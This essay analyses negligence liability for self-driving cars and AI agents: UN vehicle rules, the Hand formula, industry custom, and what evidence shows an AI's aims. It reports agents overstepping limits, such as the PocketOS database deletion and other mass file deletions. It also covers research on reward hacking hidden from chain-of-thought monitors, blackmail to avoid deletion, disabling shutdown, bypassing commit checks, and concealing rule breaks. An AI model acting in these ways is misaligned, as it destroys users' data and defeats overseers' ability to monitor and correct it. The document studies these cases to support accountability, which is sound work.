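On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, and that their supporters include China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

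Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A single accident rate does not prove compliance. The evidence must combine simulation, controlled testing and real driving. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and must report failures and safety incidents once its vehicles are on the road. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept" and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the idea. The manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a human driver, assess the system's behaviour, or both.

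The British draft relies on behaviour, with ten principles such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with vehicle approval officials to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. In its work on automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

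The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Early trials would be too small to produce statistically significant results. A fair benchmark would also be hard to set, because some roads are more dangerous than others and collision records from some police forces have been unreliable. In addition, the minister has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has driven far enough to produce collision figures.

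Comparing a system with a model of a human driver also has difficulties. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of an American driver. They reconstructed each incident on a computer and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

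The two official models of a competent and careful driver behaved very differently, even for one manoeuvre on a straight road. The first detects a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three incidents where they had not. The second generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample favours the humans somewhat, since it contains only incidents in which the driver avoided a crash. But those drivers were ordinary volunteers, and a model of a competent and careful driver should do at least as well.

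### Where rates fail for general agents

Driving suits statistical comparison unusually well because companies can count miles and a century of human driving supplies a baseline. The Department for Transport cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

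An AI agent that answers email, writes code and books travel has no standard unit for measuring its error rate, as driving has the mile. Suppose that Sebastian Heyneman's agent had sent 500 messages during ten negotiations and made one disastrous promise. Its error rate would be one in 500 per message, or one in ten per negotiation. The first figure might look better than a human assistant's record and the second far worse. The combined-rate test depends on comparing "the same type of conduct", but it gives no way to determine which type to use.

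Even if everyone agreed on which activity to compare, someone would have to count how often agents and people did it. Model providers can count requests to their own systems, but the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran it on a private computer and switched between providers, so no single provider received all its requests. Nobody records how many negotiations human assistants conduct, or how often they promise money they have no authority to spend. Failures may also go uncounted, since a company has little reason to announce that its agent deleted the company's files.

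A simple incident rate also misrepresents rare but very large harms, because it counts every incident equally. Suppose one agent causes a hundred losses of $1,000 in every million tasks, and another causes a single loss of $10 million in every ten million tasks. The second agent has one-thousandth as many incidents, but its expected loss is ten times greater, at $1 million per million tasks against $100,000. A court could weight incidents by the size of the loss, as the Hand formula does, but it would still need to know how often the large loss happens. If no such loss occurred in a million tasks, that would rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about three per million. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but thousands of copies of one model can share a flaw and fail together.

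Error rates also obscure the kind of error that concerns Rane. Suppose a bookkeeping agent makes half as many errors as human bookkeepers but occasionally pays an invoice because it follows an instruction written in the invoice's text. Its employer's checks are designed for human mistakes and may miss this one. The draft British principles address a similar danger on the road by requiring self-driving vehicles to behave in ways other road users can understand. A jury that judged the bookkeeping agent's payment itself would have no difficulty finding it unreasonable, since no competent bookkeeper would pay an invoice for that reason.

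### Can a good average excuse an avoidable act?

Diamantis thinks a system's low overall injury rate can excuse injuries that a careful human would have avoided, and Abbott thinks it cannot. Suppose a system injures 150 people over 100 million miles, a rate of 1.5 per million miles. Human drivers would have injured 200 people over the same distance, but a careful human would have avoided 30 of the system's 150 injuries. Diamantis would have the company pay for none of the injuries, because the system's rate is below the combined rate of 1.9 for human drivers and AI systems. Abbott would have it pay for the 30, and strict liability would make it pay for all 150.

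The case for Diamantis's answer is that the company spared 50 people from injury by putting its system on the road. If it has to pay for the remaining accidents, it may charge more or expand more slowly, and worse drivers will go on hurting people. But negligence law gives human defendants no credit for the harm they have prevented. A surgeon who has saved a thousand lives is still liable for carelessly leaving a swab inside the next patient. Holmes's "average of conduct" was a minimum that everyone must meet, whatever their past record.

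The analogy with the surgeon is imperfect, because the surgeon could have removed the swab without harming anyone else, whereas correcting one of a program's mistakes may cause others. If engineers make a car slower to brake for shadows, fewer cars may run into the back of it, but it may also hit more pedestrians. Some of the 30 injuries may therefore be avoidable individually but not together.

Under Abbott's answer, the company would pay for the 30 injuries as a cost of running the system, which would give it a reason to look for a better design. It would still have an advantage over human drivers if they caused more injuries through carelessness. Under Diamantis's rule, the company would have no such reason to improve the design until the combined rate fell close to its own. If a cheap software update could prevent the 30 injuries without causing others, failing to install it would be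 negligent under the Hand formula, however good the system's average was.

An average also may not show who gets hurt. Abbott would accept more collisions with white cars if there were fewer collisions in total and the white-car collisions were not disproportionately harmful. Under the more cautious British draft, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. A system that halved injuries to motorists but doubled them for cyclists could pass the combined-rate test but fail to meet that principle.

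A good record is better evidence that it was reasonable to release or use the system than that a particular action was reasonable. The building manager who chose a well-tested heating agent could rely on its record to show that the choice was careful, but not that switching off the cable was.

For general agents, another advantage of judging the act is that it does not require accident statistics, at least once a court has decided to apply negligence. A jury can decide whether a competent assistant would have promised 24,000 francs without asking first. But as O'Keefe warns, a jury has much less basis for deciding when an agent does something no human could do. The injured person may then have to prove that someone designed, tested or supervised the agent carelessly.

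## What precautions are reasonable against sub-goals that cannot be listed?

An agent's abilities are easier to list than its possible sub-goals. Developers and deployers can therefore set precautions for types of action, such as deleting, spending, publishing and using credentials, regardless of which sub-goal leads the agent to take them.

Reports of lost data suggest this is practical. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Another agent purged the email of a safety director at Meta, and a third got a file path wrong and wiped a user's home folder. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally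 deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

The warning "an agent may delete something its user wants to keep" covers all of these incidents. The reports do not show how often this happens, and some of the deletions were mistakes rather than steps in a plan. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, distinguishes errors of execution from cases where a model misunderstands what the user wants, and a check on deletions guards against both.

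### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the volume held the live data. To delete it, the agent used an access credential that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Crane says PocketOS did not know it also allowed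 deletions. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days.

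Crane wrote before the recovery and believed that the newer backups were gone too. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site and that the customer's backups only looked unavailable. The harm was therefore a few days of disruption and emergency work, not a permanent loss.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those deletions, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes Railway's account as an apparent admission of some fault. Crane says every Railway credential gave full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the setup process did not make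 it obvious which to pick. Either way, the credential involved allowed far more than its job required.

Several companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have stored the credential where the agent could not access it. Cursor could have held any destructive action until a person approved it, and according to Crane it advertised such guardrails. Railway could have applied its existing delay to every deletion, and Anthropic could have trained the model more thoroughly to ask first. To show breach, a claimant would have to prove that at least one of these omissions was unreasonable. As with the stove fire, the claimant would not have to prove that the agent's route to the harm was predictable.

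### Written rules and enforced limits

One of the agent's written rules already prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that deleting a database was far worse than anything mentioned in the rule and that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion itself shows that an instruction can fail. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and cannot be the only safeguard.

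The email purge at Meta supports the same conclusion. The director had told her agent to wait for approval. She attributed the deletions to the agent losing that instruction when it summarised a long conversation. If ordinary software had stored the approval requirement outside the conversation, the summary could not have removed it.

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts this principle to agents, whose access should shrink or grow with the task. It assigns developers to build checks that run before an agent uses a tool, deployers to decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments with limited access to files and networks. Under least privilege, a credential for managing web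 addresses could not have deleted a database.

European standards bodies are taking a similar approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws engineering requirements from the scope of a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. These requirements include separate permissions for each type of action and enforcement at a level the model cannot bypass. The paper cites an experiment by Shapira and colleagues on agents with email, lasting memory and command-line access. The agents took destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners.

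Sorting actions into classes has limits. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that if an agent deletes emails through a general-purpose tool, a check may record only that the agent used the tool without approval, not which emails it deleted. A careful deployer would give the agent narrower tools or treat every use of the general one as risky. Sorting is also difficult for a companion chatbot, which only talks, so its harmless and dangerous replies belong to the same class of action.

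### Yao's Reasonable Agent standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers that covers both agents and chatbots. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which people who act together have plans that fit together, respond to one another, and know what the others intend. Yao does not think current AI systems share plans in this sense. But they adjust to feedback and carry tasks forward much as a partner would, so users trust them and check them less. Harm can follow when a user believes the agent shares their plan but it is doing something else.

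Yao sorts interactions into three types. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. In collaborative planning, either the person sets an aim and the agent chooses the means, as in the Davos case, or the agent recommends something and the person carries it out. Yao's example of the latter is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its own sub-goals or takes unvetted actions without checking with the user.

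One incident can pass through more than one type, so a court would classify the particular step that did the harm. It would look in the log for answers to four questions:

- Had a person set an overall objective?
- Does an ordinary chain of means and ends connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

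At PocketOS, a person set the task, and the agent apparently deleted the volume to get past an obstacle. The credential made deletion possible, but nobody had knowingly permitted it. The agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. Under Yao's scheme, this is collaborative planning with an unauthorised means, not drift. The duty to ask for confirmation comes from the high risk, whatever the type of interaction.

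Under constraint verification, one of the four parts of the "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must describe any high-risk act and get approval before carrying it out. Spending caps, previews and isolated test areas serve the same purpose. Another part, epistemic transparency, requires an agent to show its sources and how uncertain it is when people may rely on its advice. Such disclosure might have warned the lawyers in *Mata*.

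Runtime grounding means checking during a long interaction that the agent is still pursuing what the user wants. A developer might make permissions expire, limit the number of tool calls, or have a separate program review the conversation when it reaches a sensitive subject. The conversation review is the measure that applies to a companion chatbot. Forensic logging means keeping tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. A court could hold missing records against whoever controlled them.

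A user can relax these controls. If a user makes an informed choice to run an agent in autonomous mode, Yao would reduce the user's own claim but would not treat the choice as permission for everything. For example, if a user tells an agent to send replies by itself, the developer may still be responsible if the agent invents and publishes accusations against a stranger.

Yao thinks courts could apply this standard more easily than one that judges the quality of an AI's output. They would check the code, logs and interface for the four features, and would need less expertise in machine learning to do so.

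### What the standard leaves out

A safeguard can exist and still do very little. Yao acknowledges that users may get so used to approval requests that they stop reading them, that displays of uncertainty may overload people, and that nobody has tested the standard empirically. Many Claude Code users switched approval requests off, which suggests that the first worry is serious. A court would have to ask how well a safeguard worked. *Operational Agency* (2026) comes closer to that question by treating the difference between brittle and robust safeguards as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care.

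Yao also says little about undoing harm in the four parts of the standard. A hosting company that had not built the agent controlled the simplest remedy for the PocketOS deletion, a 48-hour delay. Yao mentions tool providers and deployers when dividing the blame for the Davos sponsorship, but defines the standard as a duty of agent developers and focuses mainly on the agent's design and interface. Where several companies supply parts of a system, a court would need to ask what each could reasonably have done with its own part.

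Requiring a user to confirm an agent's actions mainly protects the user. The operator of the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh might have approved it if asked, and Shambaugh would have been no better off. A careful developer might have to block actions that affect outsiders, such as publishing accusations, or require a fact check first, whatever the user wants.

Yao also does not say how much precaution is enough. The standard calls for "proportionate grounding" at foreseeable high-risk points, but Yao gives no way to weigh a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents.

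### Working out how much is enough

The Hand formula supplies that comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company lets an agent manage its customers' records. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will delete records in a way that causes the customers a $3 million loss. Asking a person to confirm each deletion would cost $10,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected saving is

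(0.01 × $3,000,000) − (0.002 × $3,000,000) = $30,000 − $6,000 = $24,000.

Since $24,000 is more than $10,000, leaving out the confirmation is a breach. The calculation uses the probability of a kind of harm, here an unwanted deletion, so it doesn't require a list of the sub-goals that might lead to it.

An expected loss of $6,000 a year remains. If a careful employee checks the request and the agent still deletes the records, the customers cannot win by arguing that the company should have had the request checked, because it did. They would have to identify another precaution that was worth its cost.

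Suppose the company could also delay every deletion by 48 hours. The delay costs $4,000 a year and works better than confirmation, because someone usually notices the missing records in time.

| Precautions in place | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $30,000 |
| Confirmation | $10,000 | 0.2% | $6,000 |
| Delay | $4,000 | 0.1% | $3,000 |
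| Both | $14,000 | 0.05% | $1,500 |

Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on which others are already in place. A company that already delays deletions does not have to add confirmation, which would cost $10,000 to save $1,500. But if it already asks for confirmation and has no delay, it has to add one, because the delay would save $4,500 for $4,000. A fixed rule that every agent must ask before deleting anything would make a company that already delays deletions spend the $10,000 anyway.

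The result also depends on numbers that few people know. If the initial chance of the loss were 0.4% and confirmation removed the same four-fifths, the saving would be $9,600, and omitting confirmation would no longer be a breach. If employees approved requests without reading them, so that confirmation cut the chance only from 1% to 0.8%, the saving would be $6,000. A company can often improve both sides of the calculation by asking less often, because a request that appears only when an agent is about to destroy live data takes little time and is more likely to be read.

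In a real case, neither side would have figures this exact, but experts could estimate ranges from incident reports, the developer's tests and the company's own near misses. Rough estimates would often be enough because the difference between the two sides of the comparison would be so large. Railway had already built a delay for deletions made through its dashboard, so extending it to other deletions would probably have cost little compared with the loss of a customer's whole database.

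Krook expects developers to argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument is relevant to a claim that nobody should have released the agent, but it is a poor answer to a claim that a safeguard was missing, because the burden in the formula is the burden of adding that safeguard, not the value of the whole technology. For example, an agent that pauses before destroying a database keeps nearly all its usefulness.

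### Industry custom

A company that omits a precaution may argue that its competitors omit it too. Judge Learned Hand addressed that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radio receivers had missed weather reports of an approaching storm. Some tugs carried receivers, but there was no general custom of doing so. Hand still held the owners negligent. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the final say.

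Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examine a fairly small sample of reported American cases about machinery, vehicles and other products. They find that judges generally admit industry custom as evidence but seldom let it decide the case. They also argue that custom should carry less weight for AI, because it deserves respect when it sums up long experience of what goes wrong, and a new industry has had little time to gain that experience.

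Industry custom for coding agents is unsettled. A claimant could cite Claude Code's old default of asking before each command to show that asking was feasible, and a developer could cite the switch to a classifier to show that competent companies no longer think it necessary. A court would still have to decide whether the classifier reduces the risk as well as a person would. Yao adds that the permission systems in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex control technical risks, such as running commands or connecting to a network. They may not stop an agent before it promises money or publishes an accusation, so a developer that followed industry custom might still have no safeguard against the Davos sponsorship.

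Litigation can create a custom. Hurwitz and Lu tell the history of medical X-rays, which were first demonstrated in 1895. Many doctors regarded them as a toy, but courts began to accept X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. Agent developers might likewise start keeping approval records because they expect to need them in court.

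The date of a standard also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a court refused to let an engineering standard published in 1975 prove what the industry had known in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a court did let a later standard help to show that a safer design had been feasible. If PocketOS's customers sued Railway, they could try to use the 48-hour delay in the same way. American courts usually exclude repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. But the customers would not need to rely on the repair, because an engineering post by Abdelwahab describes a delayed deletion process that Railway was running before the incident.

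### Technical standards and professional norms

A formal standard can be more precise than custom. Courts in Hurwitz and Lu's sample usually treat compliance as evidence of care and violation as evidence of carelessness, but neither as conclusive. In one case, a judge let jurors consider standards from the International Organization for Standardization as "one of the factors". Legislatures can give standards more weight. Under a Michigan statute, courts must presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standards, though the injured person can rebut this.

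Companies that build or use AI agents do not yet have many standards to comply with. The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Choi criticises it for listing broad values such as safety and fairness while leaving the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A company can follow the framework carefully and still not know whether an agent should ask before deleting a file.

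Newer drafts are more specific but have gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares guidance available in September 2026. One NIST draft covers documentation of models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it does not cover an approval gate built around the model. Guidance on record-keeping also conflicts. One draft internet standard requires a log to include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a deployer that followed it might know that its agent had sent money but not to whom. The security organisation OWASP wants those details recorded.

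A standard must also apply to the defendant and the risk in question. Some American judges do not count workplace safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules are addressed to employers. Likewise, a certificate that a developer manages AI risks systematically would be weak evidence of whether a particular deployer gave its agent too broad a credential.

If standards are this thin, courts might defer to the profession. Doctors and lawyers usually have to meet a standard of customary care, which makes them liable if they depart from accepted practice but lets them follow a respectable minority school. Choi thinks this may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods change quickly and experts disagree about them. Developers would have to explain their customs in court, and would still be liable for plainly unacceptable practices.

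The objection to customary care is that it gives up the protection of *The T.J. Hooper*. If a respectable group of developers let agents delete live data without asking, a developer who did the same would not be liable, however easy the precaution. Hurwitz and Lu also note that the professional standard mostly applies to members of self-regulating professions, who can lose their licences for bad work, whereas software developers are generally unlicensed. Krook suggests a middle position, in which developers could rely on accepted practice only if it withstands "logical scrutiny". A practice of destroying customers' data without a check or a way to undo it would be hard to defend on that basis.

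Fathom, a group that wants experts to set and regularly update standards of care for AI, objects in its newsletter, fathomai, to leaving those standards to juries. Jurors are not experts, and they may have to judge a company's choice of tests ten years later, when a verdict is too late to guide anyone. The objection is strong for questions such as how to train a model but weaker for access and deletion, because a jury can decide whether someone should have kept a second copy of the data without understanding neural networks.

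### A company's own rules

Some developers publish rules for their own models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should minimise irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the objective and prefer reversible approaches. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and admits that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it.

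If one of these models deleted a customer's records without asking, the customer could cite the specification and an earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, as evidence that OpenAI knew irreversible actions were dangerous. Neither document would prove a breach, because a company may aim higher than the law requires and even careful training does not make a model follow every rule.

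Safety frameworks are different because they largely concern what the company's staff will do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers the safeguards required as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. If a company promises a safeguard before release and then releases the model without it, that is a human decision. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts prosecution that depended on proof of negligence, a truck without a reversing alarm backed into a police officer and killed him. The company's own safety policy called for the alarm, and the court accepted the policy as evidence of negligence.

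A claimant might also argue that by publishing a rule, the company took on a legal duty to follow it. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts usually require more, such as proof that the claimant relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk. A claimant can more easily use the company's advertising. If Cursor told customers that its guardrails could stop an agent from destroying live data, a customer who relied on that claim could argue that it was careless or misleading, even if the law did not otherwise require the guardrails.

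A claimant can use a developer's specification as evidence against it, which gives developers a reason to write vague specifications or none at all. A promise of "responsible" behaviour gives the claimant very little to cite. A promise that the system will ask before every irreversible deletion is much easier to use in court if the system deletes something without asking. But engineers need specific promises to know what to test, and users need them to know what to expect.

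The incentive would be strongest if courts treated every departure from a specification as a breach, but they generally do not treat internal policies that way. Having no rules is risky too. Hurwitz and Lu expect parties to dispute whether an AI company had a defensible safety process at all, and written rules with test results are among the best evidence that it did. OpenAI published a set of tests alongside its account of the Model Spec, which it could use to show that it had looked for departures and tried to correct them. Large developers also need specifications to coordinate their own staff, so fear of liability is more likely to make them write vague rules than no rules.

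Judges can reduce that pressure by telling jurors that a company's own rule is not the legal minimum, and that breaking it matters only to the extent that it made harm more likely. Companies can also reduce it by having ordinary software enforce their most important rules. If a model then requests a deletion despite an instruction to get approval first, the software still holds the request, and the customer keeps the data.

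## How can a court find out what a system was trying to do?

Suppose the shopkeeper whose shop flooded sues everyone involved with the heating agent. The shopkeeper has to say what somebody should have done differently. That depends on why the agent switched off the cable, although the shopkeeper doesn't have to prove what the agent intended. If the agent relied on the manager's old plan, the manager was careless. If its reasoning took account of what the cable was for and treated the saving as worth the risk, perhaps the product's maker should have kept the cable out of the agent's control. If training had rewarded low meter readings so strongly that the agent cut power wherever it could, the developer may be at fault.

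A system's reason for acting also affects causation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should prevent a repeat if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. In the second case, a defendant that had no filter could argue that one would have made no difference.

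The evidence is usually on the defendants' computers. American claimants can demand it during a lawsuit, but they must first allege enough facts to avoid dismissal. European Union law is moving towards disclosure duties and presumptions that would help claimants there.

The records may be gone by the time a claimant asks for them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, parties must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once they should expect a lawsuit. A judge can tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, will usually escape that presumption. Even complete logs will not contain a sub-goal that the model never put into words.

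### Action logs

An action log lists the agent's tool calls, with their times and results. It is usually the best evidence of what the agent did, but it may not show why.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers gave models a goal and a simulated mailbox containing messages that threatened the goal. The simulator logged every call, but the researchers still needed another language model to interpret the log, for example to decide whether a rejected call had been an attempt at the harmful action. Sometimes a model attempted the harmful action early in a run and later refused to take it. A lawyer could make such a run look malicious or responsible by choosing which part of the log to show a jury.

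The log is enough evidence for many negligence claims. If it shows that an agent deleted a live database and that no software prompted anyone for approval, the claimant has evidence of a missing check and doesn't need to show what the agent was trying to do.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning dates from the time of the act, unlike the explanation that the founder of PocketOS demanded from the coding agent after the deletion. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far better at detecting reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. OpenAI finds that its models' reasoning is still generally easy to monitor, but warns that this may not last.

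Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

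If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start of the run would correspond to 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall only from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's vocabulary would conclude that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

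A court should therefore give more weight to finding a plan to cheat in the reasoning than to finding none. Even after the accidental penalty, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a claimant has good reason to ask for the reasoning. But a lack of incriminating reasoning doesn't prove that the model wasn't trying to cheat, especially if the developer's own training discouraged the model from writing such plans down. The claimant should also ask how the developer trained the model.

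A clean training history would not prove what a system was trying to do either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour during training. The models learned to hack the reward while writing as though they were solving the problem.

Reasoning that looks like a confession can also mislead a court. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a model that recognised a rule in its reasoning, broke it anyway and reasoned about concealing this from the user. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses what seems to be the same case, in which a tool the model had to use was malfunctioning. The model stopped breaking the rule once its instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

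A reason stated in the text may also have had little effect on the decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) took 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models and regenerated the rest of the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. If a lawyer read such a sentence to a jury to explain the blackmail, the explanation would be vivid but probably wrong.

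American hearsay rules cover statements by people, so a judge would generally treat a model's reasoning as machine output rather than testimony, and ask whether it was authentic and reliable. Nobody can cross-examine a model about what it meant, but experts can put it back in the same situation and see what it does, which a court can't do with a human witness.

### Running the task again

Repeated runs are often the best way to test an explanation. Suppose experts rerun the heating agent 100 times with the old plan and 100 times with a correct one. If it switches off the cable 60 times with the old plan and twice with the correct one, the old plan was very probably a cause of the flood, whatever the agent wrote about it.

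Rerunning tests under different conditions has already changed how researchers explain several alarming results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when they threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once their instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing their maths problems.

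These explanations, which the post calls benign, may hurt a defendant's case, because if one sentence in the instructions would have prevented the harm, the precaution would have taken almost no effort.

Experts can also vary the situation to test a possible motive. In one experiment, the AI model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a project, but an automatic check blocked the commit because the existing code was full of errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. Researchers also let it choose how much of its work to have reviewed. It did not choose narrower reviews after cheating, so they found no real evidence that it was hiding anything. They caution that the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

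A fair rerun needs the full transcript, a copy of the files as they stood, and the same version of the model. Even then, websites and other outside services may have changed. Reruns can also miss rare failures, so a developer could not use 30 clean reruns to show that a one-in-a-thousand failure never happened.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research can sometimes show what a model does not write down. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect it in real time. An expert with access to the model and a saved transcript could run the transcript through it again and look for the signal at the moment of the harmful act.

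A positive result from the probe would be evidence that the model was in a state associated with cheating, but it would not show what a particular cheat was for or that the model knew it was wrong in any human sense. The expert would also need to know how often the probe gives false alarms on similar tasks. The probe might be more useful to the claimant as evidence that a precaution was available, because once an inexpensive detector exists, a developer may have to explain why it did not use one.

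### Expert witnesses

In federal courts, judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the expert's testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether the method can be tested, what its error rate is, whether other experts have reviewed it and how widely the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to engineers and other technical experts.

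An expert who only reads a transcript and says what the agent was "thinking" would probably have difficulty meeting that standard. A better method is to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt, because the true causes are usually unknown and the explanation can't be checked against them directly. In one investigation, they measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses.

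The field is young, and *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind many of these ideas, applied a two-step method of forming and testing explanations in only six environments. But a civil claimant need only show that an explanation is more likely than not, which is a much lower standard than proving to sceptical scientists that a model is malicious.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a mathematical measure of what a system was trying to do. An expert models the situation and calculates how far the system could have affected the chance of the harmful event, and how close its choices came to making that event as likely as possible. If a self-driving car's options put the chance of a collision anywhere between 2% and 80%, and its choices made it 78%, that would be evidence that the car was trying to cause the collision. The calculation suits a car in a well-defined setting,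 but it would be very hard to do for an agent on the open internet, where nobody can list all its options.

### The Operational Agency framework

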